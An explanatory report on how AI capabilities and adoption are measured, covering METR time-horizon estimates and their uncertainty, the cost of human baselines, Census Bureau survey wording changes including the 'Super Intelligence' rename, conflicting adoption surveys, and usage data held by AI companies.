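*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on November 20, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a harder set of new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Some of the new tasks are "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The 27-hour figure therefore probably depends more on judgement, and less on timed human attempts, than the roughly 50 minutes that METR reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. Collecting the missing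 human times would be slow, since each attempt could take a person a week or more.

The update also includes work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time alone is a poor baseline for this kind of work, because two people can each spend eight hours on the same task and produce work of very different quality. Organisers have to pay some people to do the task and others to judge the results, and the judges may disagree.

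### How much the gaps in the data matter

METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about five hours (less than a day of full-time work) to 66 hours (more than a week).

To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws tasks at random from its set and recalculates the horizon each time. Because the set has so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the main estimate to about 12 hours. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done very well.

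This interval is wide because there are too few long tasks. It doesn't account for how much the times of the people METR tested differed, because the calculation treats each human time as exact. The shortage of long tasks is still partly due to the cost of human trials, since adding a properly measured 40-hour task means paying people to work on it for 40 hours.

The human times are also imprecise. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and concluded that 80 percent of successful attempts take between about a third and three times the task's true length. If a task's true length is ten hours, most successful attempts will take between about three and 30 hours. On the same assumptions, the geometric mean of three such attempts would usually fall between about six and 18 hours.

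*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how errors in the human times affect the results. Accounting for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14 percent, which is modest given that an interval already covers more than a tenfold range. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

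An error that changes every task's recorded time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Suppose METR's recruits are twice as fast as typical experts. A task recorded as one hour would then take a typical expert two hours, and one recorded as eight hours would take 16. Correcting the times doubles every model's horizon, but the number of months it takes for the horizon to double stays the same.

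The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, which is expected if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

METR found a possible error in the other direction. A task may be recorded as taking 30 hours because it is long or because the only person who finished it was unusually slow. Many of the longest recorded times will come from unusually slow people, so these tasks are probably shorter on average than they appear. A rough correction for this noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, but METR could not rule out an effect as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. The two corrections may partly cancel, but nobody has enough repeated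 attempts at long tasks to know.

These errors matter most to a regulator whose rules apply above a fixed time horizon. If the human times were consistently off by a factor of 2.3, the true figure for the new 27-hour result could be about 12 or 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models improve by that factor in a little over four months, so a law that took effect at 40 hours could start about four months early or late because of errors in the human times alone. Such errors matter less to someone who only wants to know how fast AI is improving.

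An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler suspects that the stronger recruits may have done the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If they did, the longest tasks would take ordinary experts even longer than recorded, and AI would be improving faster than in METR's trend. METR could answer this without new trials by releasing information about who did which task.

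### What a hundred week-long tasks would cost

Suppose a funder wants human times for 100 tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful attempts at every task. If half of all attempts succeed, each task needs six attempts on average. The total is

100 tasks × 6 attempts × 40 hours = 24,000 hours

or nearly ten times the human time in METR's March 2025 paper. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, this would cost $1.2 million. At $150 an hour, it would cost $3.6 million.

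METR paid programmers $150 an hour in its first study of how AI affects their speed, and cut this to $50 for the second. The lower rate may be enough for an ordinary software contractor but is unlikely to attract many senior machine-learning researchers.

The success rate affects the cost as much as the wage does. If only a quarter of attempts succeed, the cost doubles. If people who fail tend to give up halfway through, the original total falls to 18,000 hours, or $0.9 million to $2.7 million. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks, testing them and managing the contractors.

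This is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and a large foundation could also afford it. But the cost grows with the length of the tasks. Lee calculated that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At the same 50 percent success rate, three successes would cost $48,000 per task, or $4.8 million for a set of 100 such tasks. At $150 an hour, the set would cost $14.4 million.

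If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. The cost of keeping a set of 100 tasks equally far ahead of the best models would also grow about tenfold each year. A funder who budgeted $1.2 million for the first year would need $12 million for the second, when each task would take a person ten working weeks. Evaluators could use fewer tasks or attempts, but their results would be less precise.

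Recruitment would be difficult even with enough money. The 24,000-hour project would already need 600 full working weeks. A programmer can do an eight-hour task on a Saturday, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced people for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. People who are free for that long may differ from typical experts, for instance because they are between jobs.

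Difficulty is also harder to define for very long tasks. One person has to fix a small bug alone because each step depends on the one before, but different people can usually work on parts of a months-long project at the same time. Cotra therefore wonders whether the time one person would take still measures how hard such a project is. A colleague at METR has suggested using the number of calendar days a large team would need. That might be a better measure, but timing it would mean paying a whole team, probably more than once.

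### Whom to recruit, and how many

A human baseline describes only the kind of people who took part. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI.

Better documentation costs little. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should also report how they recruited participants. If they summarise the human results with a figure that is neither the average nor the measure they use for the AI model, they should explain why. This is useful because a developer can make its model look better or worse by choosing whether to compare it with the average expert, the best one or a whole team.

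The number of people tested also matters. If half of the experts in a field would pass a test, a random sample of 20 will usually give a result within 22 percentage points of the truth. To get within five points, the organisers need about 400 people, which is impossible in a field with only a few hundred specialists and expensive in most others. A larger sample doesn't correct for a biased source of recruits. If contractors from one agency are faster than the rest of their profession, testing 400 of them will still overstate how fast the profession works.

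Some researchers have proposed instead testing representative samples of adults, matched to the population by age, education and other characteristics. This would work well for abilities that most adults have, such as following written instructions or spotting a false claim in a news story. A welfare office could use the results to judge whether an AI adviser understands forms better than the people who have to fill them in.

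But a representative sample of adults would be useless for most of METR's tasks, since hardly any adults can program a graphics chip. Who should be tested depends on the decision the results will inform. A company needs to test beginners with and without an AI model to learn whether it could help them produce a dangerous virus, but it needs to test virologists to learn whether the model could replace them.

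### Estimates in place of trials

Asking an expert how long a task takes is far cheaper than paying someone to do it. METR compared the two methods on tasks for which it had both an estimate and a successful attempt. Eighty percent of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single attempt. By this measure, one estimate contains roughly half as much information as one timed attempt, which seems worthwhile when the estimate takes a few minutes and the task takes 40 hours.

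However, this comparison makes estimates look more accurate than they are, because it covers only tasks that someone finished, while METR relies on estimates mainly for tasks that nobody did. Several experts may also make the same mistake, such as forgetting how long it takes to set up unfamiliar software, and averaging their answers won't remove it. Errors in task lengths made little difference to the time horizons of models released before late 2025. Those models failed most of the very long tasks, and changing a task's length from 20 hours to 40 hardly changes the curve for a model with a two-hour horizon. Now that models solve such tasks, the estimates matter much more.

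People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason not to replace trials of AI's effects with questionnaires. Guessing the length of a task is probably easier, because programmers do that regularly when planning work.

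*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models' estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need for its tasks without AI help. The resulting horizons closely follow a single growth curve from June 2023 to February 2026. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right. If the language models underestimated every human time by half, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, and the curve would fit just as well.

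Using an AI model in place of the human participant would be riskier still. Different things may be hard for a model than for a person, and a company that compared its latest model with this stand-in would partly be comparing one AI system with another. Researchers would first have to check any stand-in against real people on the same kind of task, so they would still need to run some trials.

A cheaper design would combine the methods. A funder could collect estimates for all 100 tasks, choose 20 at random and pay people to do those. If the estimates for the 20 were 50 percent too high on average, researchers could reduce the other 80 accordingly. On the assumptions above, this would take 4,800 hours and cost $240,000 at $50 an hour, a fifth of the price of timing all 100. The choice has to be random because contractors who pick their own tasks will probably avoid the hardest ones, and the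 correction will then be wrong where the estimates are least reliable.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

Some trials have become difficult to run at any realistic price. In August 2025, METR began a second study of programmers' productivity, with more participants and newer AI tools. Some programmers refused to work without AI, the problem Perrault described. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because of these refusals.

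The refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Programmers who save the most time with AI have the most to lose by working without it, so they are the most likely to refuse. Suppose half of all programmers work twice as fast with AI and the other half gain nothing. If everyone in the first group refuses, the study will show no benefit, however carefully the researchers assign the tasks. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made refusals more common, but higher pay would also attract some kinds of programmers more than others.

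METR's next approach doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which trains an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

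Using one fixed task removes another source of error, because programmers who choose their own work may save the jobs that suit AI for the days when they can use it. But the pilot covers a single task of a kind AI models are good at, so the result may not apply to writing a paper or deciding what to investigate. METR also published it as a research note, with less review than its full studies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal evidence to address the wider question for one company.

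The pilot also measures the gain from one model to another, not the gain from AI as a whole. Researchers could repeat it with each new model and multiply the results, but the errors would multiply too. If each of four comparisons were 20 percent too high, the combined figure would be about twice the true one. It would also cover only the gains since Claude Opus 4.6, because nobody has reliably measured how much faster programmers work with that model than without AI.

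The human times that METR collected before AI use became so common will therefore be hard to replace. Programmers who agree to work without AI in 2027 may be out of practice, or may be among the few who never liked the tools. In professions where most people still do a task without AI, researchers can recruit ordinary practitioners and time them. This is a reason to begin with those professions, even if the first AI systems to attempt the work are too weak for the comparison to be interesting.

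## Surveys of firms and workers

A timed trial shows how well people do a task, but not how many of them have started giving it to an AI system. Governments mostly use surveys to find that out. The US Census Bureau is a statistical agency, a public body that collects and publishes data under rules that protect confidentiality and independence. Every two weeks it surveys businesses through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions on AI since September 2023. Taxpayers fund the survey and anyone can download the results, so it doesn't depend on donors or a company's permission. Its weak point has been how it defines AI use. The Bureau changed its main AI question in November 2025 and again in October 2026, and other surveys from the same months produced estimates several times higher.

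### How the Census Bureau's business survey works

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel gets the form every two weeks, so each business gets it every twelve weeks for a year. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) estimates that the average respondent needs nine minutes to complete it. Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of research papers, gives an average response rate of 16 percent for the first rounds with AI questions. At that rate, a round brings in about 32,000 replies.

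The Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of US businesses with employees used AI, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Large companies are the most likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of companies with at least 250 employees used AI. The average was 21.1 percent for companies with five to nine employees and 23.3 percent for those with fewer than five.

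Businesses have recently predicted their own AI use fairly accurately. Economists at the Bureau and elsewhere analysed survey answers from November 2025 to January 2026 and reported that adoption should reach 22 percent within six months (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The actual figures for May to July 2026 were between 20.6 and 21.8 percent. Earlier predictions were less accurate. According to TechInformed, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, another federal agency, found that adoption at first fell short of businesses' expectations and later exceeded them.

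### From "goods or services" to "any business function"

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau chose the phrase to leave out simple jobs such as drafting emails. A furniture maker whose cameras used AI to check chairs for cracks would answer yes, but one that used a chatbot to write advertisements and chase unpaid invoices could truthfully answer no. As chatbots spread through offices, the question missed more and more of businesses' use of AI.

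Ramp, a payments company, complained about the Census Bureau's wording for nearly a year. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6 percent, based on what they spend. The complaint was reasonable, but Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, who may be keener on software than most businesses, and it misses any use of free chatbots.

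In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3 percent. Some of the increase may have been real growth while a government shutdown interrupted the survey that autumn, but most of it must have come from the new wording. The rate for large companies rose even more, from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026.

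The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, compared the last survey before the change with the first one after it and found that the gap between their results varied by industry. The gap probably varied over time too, since office chatbots were much less common in 2023. The series therefore can't be reliably repaired by multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, which would raise the rate for September 2023 from 3.7 percent to 6.4. The businesses surveyed then were not asked the broader question, and it is too late to ask them now.

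The break also left an argument unsettled about whether large companies were using AI less. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart that appeared to show their use falling from about 14 percent to 12 percent. The drop might have been a real pause in using AI for production, or just noise. Another few months of answers to the old question would probably have shown which, but the Bureau had stopped asking it.

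A standard way for statistical agencies to avoid such breaks is to use both wordings for a while. If the Bureau gave each wording to a random half of the panel for six rounds, every business would still fill in one form, and the difference between the halves would measure the effect of the wording. The estimates would be less precise during those twelve weeks, but that is a small drawback compared with keeping two years of earlier data usable.

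### "Super Intelligence" on the form

The second change came on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). For now, SI covers exactly what federal law defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.

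Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on social media. Respondents preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence" by 65 percent to 35.

The Bureau changed its form for the round that began on October 19 to ask whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that people in the industry normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A baker who uses a chatbot to write menus might well answer no for that reason. The words in brackets should prevent most such mistakes, at least among people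 who read the whole question.

So far the results show no clear effect. The rate was 24.6 percent in the last round with the old name, 24.2 percent in the first round with the new one, and 25.0 percent in the next. With about 32,000 replies a round, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.7 percentage points between two rounds, so the initial drop of 0.4 points is very weak evidence of an effect.

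Consecutive rounds also go to different panels, so a fairer comparison is between each panel's answers and its own answers twelve weeks earlier, assuming the Bureau did not replace the businesses in between. In the last four rounds before the change, the rate was on average 2.75 points higher than twelve weeks earlier. In the two rounds since, it was 2.4 and 2.6 points higher. If the new name discouraged anyone, the effect was too small to see in two rounds.

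However, the examples changed along with the name. The old form gave examples such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one mentions generative SI for marketing, virtual SI agents for customer service and SI-powered pricing. More familiar examples could remind people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. If the unfamiliar name lowered the rate by a point and the better examples raised it by a point, the changes would appear to have had no effect. Later rounds can't separate the two effects, but a random split of the panel could.

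The definition may also change again. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days from the signing to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress, including whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A definition limited to the most advanced systems would exclude much of what businesses now report and break the series a third time. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella found that federal departments' websites use both terms. Researchers comparing state and federal surveys will need to check that respondents understood the two terms to mean the same thing.

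### Why estimates run from 18 to 78 percent

Several other surveys took place around the end of 2025, and their results differ widely from the Bureau's, even though the similar timing should make them comparable. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The team worked with three central banks and an Australian university, and received funding from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with figures from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conducts among senior leaders of US firms, and the Real-Time Population Survey, a national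 online survey of workers.

The Census Bureau also asks households about AI, and its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives results from March 2026. Each year, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
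| Census business survey, November 2025 to January 2026 (Bonney and colleagues) | US businesses with employees | Share of firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employees | The same businesses | Share of employees who work at those firms | 32% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU enterprises with at least ten employees | Share of enterprises using AI | 20% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 (Allen) | US workers | Share using generative AI for work | 41% |
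| Census household survey, March 2026 (Census Bureau) | US workers | Share who have used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks | 55% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, November 2025 to January 2026 (Yotzov and colleagues) | Executives in four countries | Firms that currently use AI | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 (Allen) | Executives at US firms | AI use, weighted by employees | 78% |

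Weighting explains part of the range. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, notes that the usual Census figure counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff. Suppose a town has 90 firms with five employees each and ten firms with 500 each. If 15 of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 20 percent by firms. Those 20 firms employ 2,575 of the town's 5,450 workers, so the rate is 47 percent when firms are weighted by employees. The first figure is more useful to someone designing a grant for small businesses, and the second to someone worried about jobs.

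In the Census data, weighting by employees raises the rate from 18 to 32 percent. The Atlanta survey also weights by employees, but its rate is 78 percent, 46 points higher. Firm size can't explain this gap, because even very large firms in information, finance and professional services had an employee-weighted rate of only 60 to 70 percent in the Census survey.

Some of the remaining difference must come from how the questions are worded. A firm that uses AI once a month is a current user, but it could report using AI in the past two weeks only about half the time. Yotzov and colleagues also report particular uses, most commonly text generation. A respondent asked only about "AI" may think of robots and forget the chatbot in the sales office, which seeing "text generation" on a list may bring to mind. But Eurostat also uses a list and gets only 20 percent (up from 13.5 percent in 2024),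 so lists alone don't produce high figures.

The respondents also differ. A chief executive probably knows more about a firm's AI projects than a bookkeeper who fills in the Census form, but may be more eager to make the firm look modern. Executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions may not be typical. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences affects the answers. Researchers would have to ask similar firms two versions of the question, or ask two people in one firm the same question.

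The same problem appears when weighting matters little. In June 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that nearly half of the small employer firms in a Federal Reserve survey used AI "in some capacity" (Princeton Info, 2026, *Census Bureau: AI takes a bigger role in business*). The Census rate for small firms was less than half of that. Both figures cover small firms, so most of the difference must come from the question or from who replied.

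Survey figures for workers and firms are hard to reconcile. Bonney and colleagues report that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, and that those firms had 41 percent of all employees. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The two 41 percent figures would be consistent only if every employee of those firms used AI and nobody at any other firm did. It's much more likely that some managers don't know what their staff are doing, or that people who answer online surveys use AI more than other workers. The worker survey may also include teachers, civil servants and the self-employed, whom a survey of businesses with employees leaves out, but they would have to be very heavy users to explain the discrepancy.

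To track whether AI use is growing, sticking to one survey matters more than which survey is chosen. Under the old question, the Census rate grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Even if the level was too low, that growth rate is informative as long as the question missed about the same share of AI use throughout the year. That share probably changed a little, for the same reason that the Bureau changed the question.

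### What workers use AI for

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper, presents the most detailed public survey of AI use at work. Its data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which has run since 2020 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024.

Nobody would sit through a questionnaire about the thousands of tasks that make up the American economy, so the researchers first ask for each person's occupation. They then look up the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O*NET, a database that the Labor Department maintains, and show the person only those ten. The person ticks the ones they regularly do, and then the ones for which they used generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is

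adoption rate = workers who use generative AI for the task ÷ workers who do the task

If 200 people in the survey write reports and 80 of them use AI to do so, the rate is 40 percent. Dividing by the number of people who do the task makes the rate much more useful than a count of users. A task might have few AI users because AI is bad at it or because hardly anyone does it, and a count doesn't show which.

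In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, rates of generative AI use were highest for analysing data, interpreting information and writing, and lowest for manual work and dealing directly with people or equipment. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI, but for most tasks and in most occupations fewer than half do. People with the same job often differ in whether they use it at all.

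The results are a useful check on exposure scores, which predict how strongly AI will affect each occupation. Governments and researchers often use these scores because they are free and cover every job. Depending on the score, they accounted for between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, so a labour ministry that relied on the weakest one would be close to guessing. The scores tended to overestimate use by clerical workers, who may have less AI training or work under strict privacy rules. The survey results also differ from those based on AI companies' chat logs, partly because the logs seldom show the user's occupation.

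Private donors paid for this work: the Walmart Foundation, the Russell Sage Foundation, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth and an AI institute at Harvard Business School. The federal government pays for the basic count of firms, but the best public data on tasks depends partly on grants, which can end just as the data series becomes long enough to be valuable.

### What the surveys leave out

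Most of the headline figures come from yes-or-no questions, so they give little information about how much anyone uses AI. A firm that drafts one advertisement with AI counts the same as one that has handed its whole customer service department over to it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

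If a firm that has already answered yes starts using AI ten times as much, its survey answer doesn't change. Adoption rates are therefore a poor substitute for total use when calculating an incident rate. From November 2025 to November 2026, the share of US businesses using AI rose by about 45 percent. If requests per business also tripled, total requests would have risen more than fourfold. Incidents could then have tripled while incidents per request fell, but an analyst who had only the adoption rate would conclude that AI had become less safe per use.

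Questions about time saved get closer to measuring how much AI matters. In the Census household survey, workers who had used AI in the last week estimated how many more hours their work would have taken without it. A quarter said less than one hour, and 31 percent said one to two. But these are guesses, and the programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The estimates also don't measure the quality of the work, so a worker who saved two hours on a document with a serious mistake in it would still report saving two hours.

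Surveys also depend on respondents knowing the answers. A firm may use an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, to read invoices and pay suppliers. A manager can report that the firm has such an agent, but probably not how many payments it made or how many went to the wrong account. The manager may also not know that software the firm bought for another purpose contains AI. And if AI has taken over a whole job, a survey of the firm's current workers won't reach the person who used to do it.

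Bonney and colleagues found some evidence that this last gap matters. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts because of AI. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found no link between cuts and how widely workers used AI in their own tasks. These correlations can't show whether the changes in firms or the job cuts came first. But if researchers surveyed only workers about their tasks, they might miss the kind of AI use most closely linked to job losses.

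Even the answers to direct questions about jobs are hard to interpret. When the Bureau asked about AI's effect on total employment in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and the rest no change. Each firm counts once, so a bank that cuts 2,000 jobs and a café that hires one person cancel out. These results could therefore reflect very little effect on employment or large job losses at a few big companies.

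Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years. American employees, asked the same question, expected an increase of 0.5 percent.

### The cost of asking, and of not getting an answer

Response burden is the time and money that respondents spend answering a survey. For the Census business survey, 32,000 replies at nine minutes each come to 4,800 hours a round, or about 125,000 hours a year. If the people filling in the forms cost their employers $50 an hour, the total is about $6.2 million. The businesses pay this, so it does not appear in the Bureau's budget. Each business has an incentive to free-ride, since a manager who ignores the form saves nine minutes and can still read the results.

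Adding questions is therefore more of a burden than it seems. Three more minutes per form would take businesses a total of over 40,000 hours a year and might persuade some to stop replying. Response rates to many official surveys have been falling for years. If this survey's rate fell from 16 to 12 percent, the Bureau would need to contact about 267,000 businesses a round, instead of 200,000, to get the same number of replies. If it still contacted only 200,000, the margin of error would grow by about 15 percent.

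A response rate this low biases the results if the businesses that reply differ from those that don't. Suppose 20 percent of all firms use AI, and that 20 percent of users return the form but only 15 percent of other firms do, perhaps because users find the questions more relevant. The overall response rate is then 16 percent, as in the real survey, but 25 percent of the replies come from users. The survey would overstate adoption by a quarter, and sending out more forms wouldn't correct the error.

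Statisticians can correct for some nonresponse bias by giving more weight to replies from under-represented kinds of firm. They know every firm's size and industry, so they can adjust for those, but not for interest in AI, which they learn about only from the firms that reply. They could check for the remaining bias by telephoning a small random sample of the nonresponding firms until most of them answer, then comparing their rate of AI use with that of the original respondents. Each answer would be expensive to get, but a few hundred would be enough to reveal a large bias.

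### Proposed repairs

Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for EIG, that most of the machinery for better official data already exists. Several of the report's eleven recommendations only add questions to existing surveys. The Census Bureau would ask about AI every year in its Annual Business Survey, which is larger and more detailed than the fortnightly survey, and would add its longer set of AI questions to the latter more often. AI questions would also go into the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which counts hires and layoffs, and the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. These steps would produce the numbers policymakers most often ask for, but would increase the burden on respondents.

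Other steps would make more use of records the government already holds, which would take little or none of businesses' time. The Bureau could match firms' answers about AI to payroll records and compare hiring and layoffs at firms that use AI with those at similar firms that don't. That comparison would be far better evidence than managers' answers about whether AI changed their headcount. The Bureau could also add occupations to its quarterly workforce data, which would show, for example, whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior programmers. Goldschlag would combine the same quarterly data with university records to follow graduates into work, and with a national directory of new hires to make the data more timely. The Bureau could also count new AI businesses separately in its statistics on business formation, and the government could encourage detailed studies of the matched records.

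The last two steps need the consent of AI companies. Goldschlag wants them to sign more data-sharing agreements with statistical agencies and to publish their usage data in a standard format. If an agency could match an AI company's list of business customers to its own register of firms, it would know which firms pay for AI and how much they use it, without surveying them. This would measure how intensively firms use AI better than any new survey question.

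The eleven steps are recommendations without funding. Goldschlag's summary gives the benefit of each step but not its cost, so a legislator can't use it to tell which would do the most good per dollar. Linking existing records is probably the best place to start, since it would add value to the answers businesses already give.

The main proposal in Congress is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025 with support from Democrat John Hickenlooper. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions about AI at work to federal surveys and require the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce. The department would also have to monitor how people move between jobs that AI affects and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI might automate. Employers would have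 to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on their use of AI would remain voluntary.

The duty to disclose would produce data that no survey now collects, but its value would depend on what counts as a factor. A company might blame falling sales for layoffs that were possible only because AI let it manage with fewer people. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the bill in July 2026, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked Congress to set standard definitions so that different figures could be compared. The Census question changed twice in a year, so standard definitions seem at least as urgent as new questions.

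At the time of the hearing, the sponsors were still trying to win support for the bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's description of the bill mentions no funding. Permission to hire AI experts doesn't include the money to pay them, which Congress normally provides through separate spending bills. Without that money, the Labor Department would have to pay for the new hub and the extra survey questions by cutting something else, possibly another survey.

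## Usage records held by AI companies

The company that supplies an AI agent can look up how many invoices the agent has paid, but a manager filling in a survey usually can't. The company logs every request because it has to bill customers, limit heavy users and notice when something breaks. Companies already pay to collect these figures, but the public lacks them because the companies keep them private.

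### What a provider can count for almost nothing

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They therefore know how many requests each customer makes and how many tokens it sends and receives. They also know how many accounts were active in a given week, though one person may have several accounts and a family may share one. Business customers supply a name and billing address, which the provider could match to an industry. Personal accounts seldom identify the user's employer, even when people use them at work.

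Refusals are a little harder to count. If a filter blocks a request, the system can log that automatically, but if the model writes its own refusal, another program has to recognise it. The count is also hard to interpret without context. Suppose a provider refuses 2,000 requests about growing pathogens in March and 3,000 in April. More people may have asked, or the company may have made its filter stricter.

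Finding out what people use AI for requires reading their conversations, which language models now do cheaply. If a classifier costs $1 per million tokens to run, classifying a million conversations of 5,000 tokens each costs $5,000. The staff who design the categories and check the labels will cost far more, but still very little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Competition and the fear of lawsuits probably explain more of the secrecy than privacy does. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on companies' motives. The researchers checked 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for seven kinds of information, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reporting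 was sparse, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

Outsiders can't find out where a developer got its training data, how much it spent on a model or how it treated its moderators. Reuel and colleagues learned in interviews that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or a rule requires them. The study did not cover usage records, but the same is probably true of them, since outsiders can't reconstruct those either.

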